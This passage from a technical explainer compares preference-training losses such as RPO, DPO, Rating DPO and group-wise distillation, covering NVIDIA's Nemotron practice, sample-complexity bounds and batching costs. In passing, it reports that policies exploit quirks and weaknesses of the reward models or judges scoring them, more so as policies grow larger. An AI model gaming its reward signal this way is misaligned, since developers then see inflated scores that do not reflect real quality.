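The same judge supplies the training signal and measures success, which is useful for comparing how effectively each loss raises a given score. However, a policy that exploits a quirk of the judge would also appear to improve. This could account for some of the 93.8% AlpacaEval win rate after three online rounds, which was not checked with another judge. The judge had also indirectly influenced the starting models, which learned from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a model NVIDIA had already trained with RPO on the same judge's scores.

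The Nemotron-4 developers introduced RPO partly because DPO damaged other abilities as it improved conversation. Sun and colleagues found that RPO and DPO tied, but they did not test that claim because they did not compare the losses on knowledge, maths or code.

The most important missing test is offline RPO with the learned reward model's scores. Most developers who would consider RPO are in this situation, and their score gaps would contain errors. Sun and colleagues recommend repeated offline training with backward-KL RPO when human labels are the main source of data, but the scores would then have to come from a learned reward model. Their results support repeating the training, but give no reason to choose RPO over DPO.

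### What NVIDIA has used since

NVIDIA continued to use RPO for the 8-billion-parameter *Nemotron-H* (2025). The developers ran offline RPO on general prompts, another round on precise instructions, and a final round on responses from the model itself. They found that multiplying the rewards by a larger constant in the last round improved benchmark scores. With the backward KL, a larger constant makes RPO more like DPO. In earlier tests on 200,000 pairs, they found only "marginal differences" between several rounds of RPO and several rounds of DPO. RPO produced the best version of one test model, and DPO produced the best version of another.

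RPO's most impressive result is in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). Two rounds of online RPO raised the 49-billion-parameter Super model's score on Arena-Hard from 69.1 to 88.1. The model also improved on every other benchmark the developers used except IFEval. They set beta to 0.00001 and $\eta$ to 3, so a score gap of 0.2 gives a target log-ratio difference of 60,000. No ordinary training run would get near that, so the implicit gap stays close to zero and RPO pushes responses apart with a strength that depends on their scores. The result is therefore little evidence about the value of matching the gaps. For the larger Ultra model, the developers used GRPO instead.

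The model card for NVIDIA's *llama-3.3-nemotron-super-49b-v1.5*, an update of Super, lists RPO for chat, reinforcement learning with checkable answers for reasoning, and repeated DPO for tool use.

For its next generation of models, NVIDIA moved chat training to online reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring each from 1 to 5. The developers chose this kind of reward model because earlier work had found it harder to exploit than Bradley-Terry models. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the reward model compares each with the next in a circle, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each response's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. The score gaps still influence training through these rewards, but there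 is no target for the implicit gap.

Policies still exploited weaknesses in reward models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reported that this became more likely as policies grew larger, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. NVIDIA therefore built the reward model from Ultra itself. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA trained a specialist chat model for Super, using a similar reward model to compare the specialist's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4. It then trained Super to match the token probabilities of this and other specialists on text that Super had written.

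NVIDIA still uses DPO, but in a smaller role. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which also handles images and video, it combined DPO with a loss that classifies individual responses as good or bad. The labels recorded only whether an answer was correct, so there was no score gap to use. The documentation for NeMo RL, NVIDIA's current training library, lists DPO, PPO and GRPO among its algorithms, but not RPO.

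## Rating DPO: using recorded preferences and score gaps together

RPO learns only from the score gap. If the reward model scores response A 0.2 higher than response B, but a person who compared them preferred B, that comparison has no effect on training. DPO uses the comparison and ignores the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the comparison and the score gap as separate, imperfect measurements of one hidden reward, and derives two main methods for combining them.

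### RDPO adds the scores to the reward

Rating DPO (RDPO) starts from the RLHF objective but gives the policy two rewards. One is $r$, the unknown reward behind the preference labels. The other is the recorded score, $\hat r$, multiplied by $\beta/\beta_1$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\hat r(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

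The new coefficient, $\beta_1$, sets how much the scores count. A smaller value means more trust in them. The algebra from the first section gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\right)$$

Solving for $r$ and subtracting one response from the other cancels $Z(x)$. The gap in $r$ is then $h - (\beta/\beta_1)\,g$, where $h$ is the implicit gap and $g$ the score gap, both measured as the preferred response minus the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

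$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(h - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\right)$$

This is the ODPO loss with an offset proportional to the score gap. The derivation adds an interpretation for pairs where $g$ is negative because the label and the scores disagree. If $\beta_1 = \beta$, the pair starts with a weight of 0.95 when a labeller prefers A to D, as the scores predict, and 0.05 when the labeller prefers D. RDPO discounts a label that the scores contradict, but it never trains against the label, because the weight is always positive.

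As $\beta_1$ grows very large, the offset disappears and RDPO becomes DPO. As $\beta_1$ approaches zero, the scores dominate the optimal policy and the KL penalty becomes negligible. Early in training, however, a very small $\beta_1$ gives every pair whose label and scores agree a weight near 1, whether the score gap is 0.2 or 3.0.

Viano and colleagues also derive Rating IPO (RIPO), which replaces the logistic loss with IPO's squared error, $(h - (\beta/\beta_1)\,g - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. This is the distillation loss with $\tfrac{1}{2}$ added to every target.

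### ML-RDPO fits both kinds of evidence to one reward

The second method, maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO), asks which reward would make the recorded labels and scores most probable. It assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that each recorded score gap equals the true gap plus Gaussian noise with variance $V$. It also assumes that the label and the noise are independent once the prompt and the two responses are known. The probability of observing both is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum. For a pair with true gap $\Delta$, leaving out constants, the log-likelihood is

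$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \frac{(g - \Delta)^2}{2V}$$

Replacing the true gap with the policy's implicit gap and changing the sign gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(h) + \frac{(g - h)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distillation loss, weighted by $1/(2V)$. Raising $V$ from very small to very large moves the objective from effectively only distillation to only DPO.

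The two terms can also use different pairs. If half of the dataset has no scores, developers can drop the squared term for that half. This doesn't work for RDPO, because its loss needs a score gap for every label. Viano and colleagues suggest first fitting a reward model to the available scores and using it to estimate the missing ones.

### Does RDPO count the same quality twice?

When labels and scores measure the same reward, RDPO counts that reward twice. If A scores 0.2 higher than B and 55% of labellers choose A, as that gap predicts, then with $\beta_1 = \beta$ the RDPO loss is lowest at an implicit gap of 0.4. ML-RDPO avoids this problem because both terms of its loss are lowest at an implicit gap of 0.2.

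The table gives the implicit gap that minimises each loss for A-B and A-D. In the middle column, labellers disagree as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In the last column, the response with the higher score always wins.

| Method | Labels vary | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 and 3.0 | None |
| Distillation | 0.2 and 3.0 | 0.2 and 3.0 |
| RDPO, $\beta_1 = \beta$ | 0.4 and 6.0 | None |
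| RIPO, $\beta_1 = \beta$ | 0.25 and 3.45 | 0.7 and 3.5 |
| ML-RDPO, $V = 1$ | 0.2 and 3.0 | 0.56 and 3.05 |

RDPO's double counting changes how far the policy moves but not which responses it favours. Its optimal policy also maximises a weighted average of the two rewards, with this KL coefficient:

$$\beta' = \frac{\beta\,\beta_1}{\beta + \beta_1}$$

The weights are $\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$ on the reward behind the labels and $\beta/(\beta+\beta_1)$ on the scores. If the two rewards agree, their average is the same reward, and the result is ordinary DPO with a smaller beta. Setting both coefficients to 0.1 gives $\beta' = 0.05$. To weight the two sources equally while keeping the usual penalty of 0.1, developers would have to set both to 0.2.

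The last column shows a more basic problem, which arises when the label merely records which score was higher and so contains no independent evidence. If the scorer overrates a response, the label reflects the same error. With such labels, RDPO is just ODPO, and ML-RDPO's independence assumption is false. The main experiments have this problem because they use a version of UltraFeedback whose labels and ratings both come from GPT-4.

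### How much data the labels save

The theoretical case for the new methods concerns how many labelled pairs each one needs. Write $J_\beta(\pi)$ for a policy's value under the RLHF objective with the true reward. For DPO, Viano and colleagues cite an earlier bound on the shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{labels}}}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{labels}} = \frac{c\,R^2 e^{4R} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

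$N$ is the number of pairs, $R$ is the highest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $c$ is a constant. $C_{\max}$ is a measure of coverage like the one in REBEL's guarantee, but for the worst policy that training could choose.

The exponential factor has the largest effect. Raising $R$ from 3 to 4 means DPO needs nearly a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee. Labels contain little information about the size of a large gap, since the response with the higher reward wins almost every time whether the gap is 5 or 8. Distinguishing the two gaps using labels alone takes hundreds of comparisons, while accurate scores give the gap directly.

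RDPO's bound also depends on the error in the scores, which is the average squared difference between the recorded and true gaps:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{scores}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\text{true gap} - \text{score gap}\big)^2\Big]$$

$$J_{\beta'}(\pi^*) - J_{\beta'}(\pi_{\mathrm{RDPO}}) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\min\{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{labels}},\, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{scores}}\}}\right)$$

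With accurate scores, the exponential disappears from the bound. As the scores get worse, the bound rises in proportion to the typical error in the score gaps, up to DPO's level. More labels reduce DPO's error but not the error in the gaps, so with enough labels the scores no longer improve the guarantee.

ML-RDPO's bound replaces the minimum with

$$\min\{e^{4R} R^2,\ R^2 + V\}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

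up to constants and logarithmic factors. (The theorem in the main text has $e^{R}$, but the proof gives $e^{4R}$.) With $V = 1$, going from a reward range of 3 to 4 now takes about 1.7 times as many pairs.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- Both responses in a pair are independent samples from the same distribution, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy can represent the optimal solution for any reward within the allowed range.
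- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss, among policies that keep the gap inside the logistic function between $-R$ and $R$.
- For RDPO, $\beta_1$ equals $\beta\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{scores}}/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{labels}}$, although developers know neither error.
- For ML-RDPO, the scores have unbiased Gaussian noise of known variance that is independent of the labels.

Ratings in the wrong unit can have a large error even if they rank every response perfectly.

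$C_{\max}$ is a bigger practical obstacle to using the bounds. It is enormous for a language model, because some policies always generate a response that the data almost never contains. Viano and colleagues prove a version of the bounds that only needs the data to cover the best policy's responses, but it requires an extra penalty that they found could make training unstable.

The bounds also don't prove that combining the sources beats using the better one alone. If labels and scores have equal errors, the proof gives the combination the same error as either. Averaging two independent measurements would normally do better, but the RDPO proof doesn't assume independence, partly because UltraFeedback violates it. RDPO's guarantee also isn't directly comparable with DPO's, since it applies to the weaker penalty $\beta'$. The theory describes how combining the sources protects against relying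 on the wrong one, and developers need to know roughly how reliable each source is to set up that protection.

The exponential may matter less in practice than it does in the bound, since errors in large gaps hardly change what the policy writes.

### Graded labels without exact scores

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a weaker but more general result for labels such as "slightly better" and "about the same". Llama 3's annotators chose among four strengths of preference, but its developers merged the two strongest in training and discarded the rest.

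Liu and colleagues assign each label a number between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability in the cross-entropy loss, as MMPO does. Their only assumption about the labels is that the average number across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

Under that assumption, finer labels never increase the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. The result covers reward models and DPO with graded labels, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is. A biased scorer violates the assumption.

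To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues treated a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used its preference probabilities to generate labels of varying detail. They trained small reward models on each kind of label and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
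| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle option. On data like the training data, the differences were under 1 point. The simulation was built to satisfy the assumption, and its two-level labels are random draws that sometimes favour the worse response. Labels that always favour the higher score don't have this noise, so replacing them with graded labels might help less.

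A second experiment shows that the proportion of ties in the data affects the size of the score gaps. When a quarter of the labels were ties, Gemma's cross-entropy loss against the true probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60, while its RewardBench accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Without ties, the model had mostly ranked responses correctly but was far too confident about the size of the gaps. For methods that train on the gap, the drop in loss could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

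### Results on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

Viano and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, starting from versions with no prior preference training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The baselines were DPO, IPO, SimPO, distilled DPO, RPO and MaPPO.

RDPO ranked first on Arena-Hard for all three models and second or third on AlpacaEval, where ML-RDPO ranked first for Zephyr and Mistral and RPO ranked first for Llama. In direct comparisons between the trained models, RDPO did well against every baseline. ML-RDPO generally did better than RDPO on Zephyr and Mistral but slightly worse on Llama, where IPO and RPO were also strong.

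Most methods used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. IPO used a higher beta and a lower learning rate, and distilled DPO used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. For their own methods, Viano and colleagues tried five values each of $\beta_1$ and $V$ on Zephyr, then used the best values for all three models. The table shows the AlpacaEval win rates from this search. The starting model scored 15.1%, and the standard errors are at most 1.5 points.

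| RDPO, $\beta_1$ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, $V$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

(The caption gives the opponent as the starting model, but a model would win about half of its comparisons with itself. The opponent was probably GPT-4, as in the main tests.)

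The first row gives reason to doubt the DPO baseline. When $\beta_1$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the offset is only a tenth of the score gap, so RDPO is close to DPO. That setting left the model worse than before training. DPO with the same beta and learning rate probably did badly on Zephyr too, and more carefully chosen settings might have brought its results much closer to RDPO's. ML-RDPO's collapse at $V = 1$ is harder to understand, and Viano and colleagues don't explain it.

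At the best value of $V$, 0.01, ML-RDPO is almost identical to distillation, because for a score gap of 1 the squared term's initial gradient is 200 times the DPO term's. It is therefore puzzling that ML-RDPO beat distilled DPO. Their learning rates differed by a factor of ten, which may explain more of ML-RDPO's advantage than the preference labels do.

$\beta_1$ also probably doesn't mainly measure trust in the scores. For the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the best value was 0.005, a twentieth of the best value for Zephyr, but the accuracy of a rating doesn't depend on which model trains on it. If anything, the theory predicts a larger $\beta_1$ for a smaller model, because it has fewer possible policies and so a smaller error from the labels. A low $\beta_1$ also weakens the KL penalty, so the search may have been tuning how aggressively to train.

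The ranking of methods also changed with model size. Viano and colleagues retuned the baselines for the SmolLM2 models. At 135 million parameters, RPO and RIPO performed best. RDPO was level with them at 360 million and clearly ahead at 1.7 billion.

### Wrong and missing scores

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two responses' scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B with RDPO. As the number of swaps rose, performance fell quickly with $\beta_1 = 1/40$ but hardly changed with the more cautious $\beta_1 = 1/10$. Adding Gaussian noise to the ratings gave a similar result on all three models. The two settings performed about equally at low noise, and $\beta_1 = 1/10$ performed better at high noise.

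RDPO's loss makes this plausible. Swapping the scores of A and D turns an offset of 3.0 into -3.0, so with $\beta_1 = 1/10$ the pair's initial weight drops from 0.95 to 0.05. The pair then contributes little to training, but it doesn't push the policy towards D, whereas ML-RDPO with $V = 0.01$ would push the policy hard towards D. The reported noise tests cover only RDPO.

In both tests, only the scores were wrong. The labels still came from the original ratings, so they provided the independent evidence that the method needs. Neither test covers the case where one reward model produces both the labels and the scores, and its errors affect both. The results are more encouraging for developers who have human labels as well as reward-model scores.

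Missing scores are less of a problem. On Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

### Do these results contradict NVIDIA's?

In NVIDIA's controlled comparison, offline RPO did no better than DPO, and the squared loss did worse. Viano and colleagues found clear gains from using the scores, including with ML-RDPO at a setting where the squared loss dominates. That last result conflicts most sharply with NVIDIA's, though the two groups used very different data. NVIDIA's responses came from the starting model, while Viano and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many other models and were rated by a different judge from the one used in the final evaluation.

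Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA searched beta values from 0.001 to 0.01 for RPO, far below the 0.1 that Viano and colleagues used for DPO. Sun and colleagues also used half the learning rate. If DPO does better with a lower beta on UltraFeedback too, RDPO got some of that benefit automatically, because its effective beta was 0.05.

The two groups may have tested different versions of RPO. Viano and colleagues write the loss as the KL divergence from the policy's probability to the target, while NVIDIA writes it from the target to the policy. The gradient of Viano and colleagues' version vanishes when the implicit gap is very large, even if the gap is wrong. If their code follows their formula, this could be why they found RPO difficult to tune. Both versions are smooth, although Viano and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a loss that isn't.

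NVIDIA's result is therefore better evidence about whether score gaps improve on well-tuned DPO, at least when the scores and labels come from one judge. It provides little evidence about combining scores with separate human labels, which NVIDIA didn't test. The most useful missing experiment would be to train models with DPO, ODPO and RDPO on human-labelled pairs with reward-model scores, searching beta equally widely for each method.

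## Four responses scored by one reward model: what separate pairs lose

Most of the losses so far work on one pair at a time, but developers usually score several responses to each prompt. Four responses form six pairs. In the running example, where A, B, C and D score 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and -1.0, the score gaps are:

| Pair | A-B | B-C | C-D | A-C | B-D | A-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

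The common practice of pairing the best response with the worst keeps only the pair A-D. DPO then trains the model to prefer A to D, but gives it no information about C, or about B, which is nearly as good as A. Training on all six pairs recovers some of this information, and how much depends on the target the loss sets for each pair.

### Constant targets contradict each other

Suppose developers train on all six pairs with IPO, which gives every pair the same target gap in implicit reward, $c$. The targets for A-B and B-C imply that A's implicit reward should be $2c$ above C's, but the target for A-C is only $c$. No policy can meet all six targets, so training minimises the total squared error across them.

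In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) solved this problem for rankings of films and web pages. When the data covers every pair equally, the best-fitting value for an item is the sum of its targets against the other items, divided by the number of items. A wins three comparisons, so its value is $3c/4$. B wins two and loses one, so its value is $c/4$.

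| Response | Sum of targets | Best-fitting implicit reward | Score minus the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3c$ | $3c/4$ | 1.175 |
| B | $c$ | $c/4$ | 0.975 |
| C | $-c$ | $-c/4$ | -0.325 |
| D | $-3c$ | $-3c/4$ | -1.825 |

The compromise spaces the responses evenly. With IPO's usual target of 0.5, A ends up 0.25 above B and B ends up 0.25 above C, although the score gaps are 0.2 and 1.3. The policy has learned the full ranking but not the size of the score gaps. The even spacing matches the Borda count, an old voting method that awards points by position.

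Jiang and colleagues also give a simple test for contradictions, adding up the targets around a triangle of responses. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives $c + c - c = c$, while consistent targets would give zero. If every target is plus or minus the same constant, every triangle fails the test, so the contradiction appears even when the ranking is perfect and the labels have no noise.

DPO on all six pairs begins in much the same way. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the first step pushes A, B, C and D in the ratio 3 : 1 : -1 : -3. But DPO has no finite optimum here. *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) restates the classical result that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. When the reward model supplies the labels, D never wins, so no chain leads from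 D to the other responses.

### Score gaps on all six pairs lose nothing

Score gaps pass the triangle test because 0.2 + 1.3 - 1.5 = 0. A sufficiently flexible policy can meet all six targets at once, which reproduces the spacing of the scores exactly.

With a squared loss, the six pairs are also equivalent to a single loss over the group. Let $e_k$ be the implicit reward of response $k$ minus its score. The error on a pair is then $e_i - e_j$, and for $K$ responses

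$$\sum_{i<j} (e_i - e_j)^2 = K \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k - \bar e)^2$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the $K$ errors. To prove this, sum $(e_i - e_j)^2$ over every ordered pair, which counts each pair twice. Expanding the square gives $2K\sum_k e_k^2 - 2\big(\sum_k e_k\big)^2$, which equals $2K$ times the sum of squared deviations from the average. Halving it gives the result.

At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so each error is the score with its sign flipped. The six squared gaps add up to 23.07, which is four times 5.7675, the sum of the four squared deviations in the last column of the table above.

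The right-hand side compares each response's error with the group average, so any offset that all the responses share cancels, including the one from the normalising constant. Distillation on all six raw gaps is therefore already a joint loss over the four responses. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves the equivalent result for randomly drawn pairs, where the expected squared error on a pair is twice the expected squared deviation of a single response.

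*GVPO* (Group Variance Policy Optimization, 2025) and its successor *GVPO++* (2026) use the centred form. For each response, their loss subtracts the group's average implicit reward from the implicit reward and the group's average score from the score, then matches the two differences. The squared loss that NVIDIA tested on four responses also has this form. It equals the six-pair sum multiplied by 2/9, so it uses no information from the scores that the six pairs don't contain.

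The identity holds only when the loss uses squared errors and raw gaps and weights every pair equally. Spreading the six pairs over different batches doesn't change the minimum, but it makes individual steps noisier. RPO's backward KL has no such identity, but its targets are also consistent, so a policy that can fit them all reaches the same solution.

Three of the six pairs can be enough, because the gaps for A-B, B-C and C-D determine the other three by addition. But errors add up too, so if each of these gaps comes out 0.1 too large, the A-D gap comes out 0.3 too large, and there is no direct comparison between A and D to correct it.

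### Where gap targets still lose information

Suppose developers pair the best response with the worst and the second-best with the third-best, which gives A-D and B-C. This uses all four responses, and both targets are correct. But nothing connects the two pairs, so training can raise or lower B and C together without affecting the loss. Comparisons can't determine the relative standing of two groups that they never link, a point that *Top-$K$ Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) traces to a 1957 paper.

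The table shows four policies with zero distillation loss on the pairs A-D and B-C. Here $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of 25%.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 47.8% | 39.1% | 10.7% | 2.4% |
| Implicit rewards of B and C too high by 3, relative to A and D | 4.6% | 74.8% | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| Implicit rewards of B and C too low by 3, relative to A and D | 90.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
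| Each pair centred on the same level | 62.7% | 26.8% | 7.3% | 3.1% |

In the second row, C is over four times as probable as A. In the third, D is more probable than B. Gradient descent moves the two members of a pair equally far in opposite directions, so it would end up at the last row if it could adjust each response independently. That outcome is much better, but the implicit gap between A and B is 0.85 instead of 0.2, and the scores did not influence that gap. Adding any one of the four missing pairs would fix the problem.

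Changing the gaps before training can also lose information, even with all six pairs. A developer worried about extreme scores might cap every gap at 2.0. That changes the targets for A-D and B-D, but C-D keeps its target of 1.5. The targets no longer add up, since A-C and C-D imply 3.0 for A-D, whose target is now 2.0. The least-squares compromise shrinks the C-D gap to 1.05, although the cap was meant to change only gaps above 2.0.

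Rating IPO has a similar problem when the higher-scoring response always wins. It adds 0.5 to every gap, so the targets are 0.7 for A-B, 1.8 for B-C and 2.0 for A-C. The first two add up to 2.5, which doesn't match the A-C target of 2.0.

The simple remedy is to transform each score before subtracting. Capping the scores, or taking their logarithms if all are positive, changes the gaps but keeps them consistent. ODPO's offsets are inconsistent because it takes the logarithm of the gap itself.

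### When the policy can't fit every gap

So far, any connected set of pairs with consistent targets has led to the same policy, because the policy could fit every target. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the policy can't do this, DPO finds the closest fit available, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Changing the mix of pairs therefore changes the resulting policy, even with unlimited, accurate labels.

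Their example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$, each has probability 1/3. Any change to $\theta$ that favours the middle response over the worst also makes the best one less likely.

If most pairs compare the middle response with the worst, training raises $\theta$ to fit them, and the best response loses probability. The table shows the result for $\beta = 1$, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The last two rows show the results of distillation on the same pairs.

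| Loss | Pairs in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 50 middle-worst, 5 of each other pair | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO | Equal numbers | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Distillation | 50 middle-worst, 5 of each other pair | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Distillation | Equal numbers | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |

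With the lopsided data, both losses make the policy worse than it was before training. Exact score gaps don't help, because the policy can't represent them all and the loss determines which errors matter.

A natural answer to that question is the fit that RLHF picks. Gopalan and colleagues show that when beta is large, so that the policy stays near the reference, this is the best fit with each response weighted by its probability under the reference policy. Distillation on pairs drawn at random from the reference uses the same weighting. Selecting the best and worst of several samples changes it by giving extreme responses more influence. This favours keeping all the pairs, at least when the loss has gap targets. Xiao and colleagues found that wide pairs work well with DPO, which has no such targets.

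It's unclear how closely a real language model resembles this one-parameter policy. Fisch and colleagues argue that language models have far more parameters than there are training pairs, which suggests they could fit almost any set of gaps. But developers stop training long before the model fits the gaps, and every update changes the probabilities of many responses at once. I expect the restriction to matter most when developers train only a small part of the network.

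Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty discourages them from absorbing anything that would change the RLHF solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between DPO (46.6%) and AuxDPO (52.0%) was smaller. These are large gains, but the language-model experiments didn't vary the choice of pairs, so they are only indirect evidence that the mix of pairs causes problems in practice.

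### Comparing responses to different prompts

One obstacle to comparing responses to different prompts in a batch is that the scores for each prompt have an arbitrary offset. This makes a reward model "not an absolute measurement device", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

The other obstacle would remain even with perfectly calibrated scores. Suppose a second prompt also has four equally likely responses, each scoring 3 points less than its counterpart among A to D. The optimal policy gives them the same probabilities as before, from 47.8% down to 2.4%, because the probabilities for each prompt must sum to 100%. The best responses to the two prompts therefore differ by 3 in score but have the same implicit reward. The normalising constant accounts for this difference and doesn't cancel when the prompts differ, so it would be a mistake to train the gap in implicit reward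 to equal 3.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, tried to get around this without scores. Their method compares each preferred response with every rejected response in the batch, including those for other prompts. Before applying the DPO loss, it multiplies each implicit gap by a weight proportional to $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two prompts' embeddings and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The reasoning is that similar prompts should have similar normalising constants, and dissimilar prompts get little weight. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats the constant as the same for all prompts.

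They trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, and GPT-4 compared its responses with the preferred responses in the test set.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| All comparisons weighted equally | 68.4% |
| 80% of the weight on the same prompt, the rest spread equally | 69.9% |
| Weighted by prompt similarity | 78.5% |

Comparing responses across prompts indiscriminately did worse than DPO, as the theory predicts, while weighting the comparisons by similarity did better. But the explanation doesn't quite fit the settings. With $\tau = 0.5$, an unrelated prompt at distance 1 still gets 14% as much weight as the same prompt. In a batch of eight unrelated prompts, about half of the total weight therefore goes to comparisons across prompts, far more than the 20% that did worse than DPO. The percentages are also all consistent with a test of 256 prompts, which would give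 each a standard error of nearly 3 points, while the method's lead over DPO on summarisation was only about 1 point.

A different approach is to train the reward model on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would tie its scores for those prompts together. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated this with an existing reward model as the annotator. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so a noisy annotator labels them correctly more often. The resulting reward models were better at picking the best of 500 responses. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality and shrank when they were the best and worst of ten.

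This supports cross-prompt labels as a way to train reward models, but it doesn't test whether scores become comparable across prompts, because picking the best of 500 only compares responses to the same prompt. People may also find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an answer to a physics question. Even if they can, the normalising constant prevents developers from using score gaps between prompts directly as targets for the policy.

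### Six pairs need only four responses

Saving computation is a poor reason to discard pairs. A training program that treats the six pairs as separate examples processes each response three times, or twelve responses in total. But the loss needs only one implicit reward per response, and subtracting these rewards to get the six gaps takes almost no computation. Keeping the four responses in the same batch lets the program process each one once, so it processes four responses instead of twelve. With sixteen responses, it processes 16 instead of 240.

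The prompt is still processed once for every response, which is wasteful when prompts are long. Cho (2026), in *Preference Packing*, puts the prompt into the model once, followed by all the responses in a single sequence. A mask stops each response from reading the others, and each response's position numbers start where the prompt ends, so the probabilities are the same as before. For a 600-token prompt with four 200-token responses, the totals are:

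| Arrangement | Tokens to process |
|---|---|
| Six separate pairs | 9,600 |
| Four responses, each with its own copy of the prompt | 3,200 |
| One prompt followed by four responses | 1,400 |

Cho tested packing only on datasets of pairs, since almost all open preference datasets have two responses per prompt. On three datasets, packing cut training time by 20% to 22% and peak memory by 20% to 37%. The headline claim of at least 37% less training time assumes that developers use all the saved memory for larger batches. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, packing alone made training 1.53 times as fast, grouping examples of similar length alone made it 2.62 times as fast, and combining the two made it 3.22 times as fast.

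The idea is older than Cho suggests. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) had already applied it to pairs and measured speedups of 1.1 to 1.5 times. The gains were largest on long examples with long prompts.

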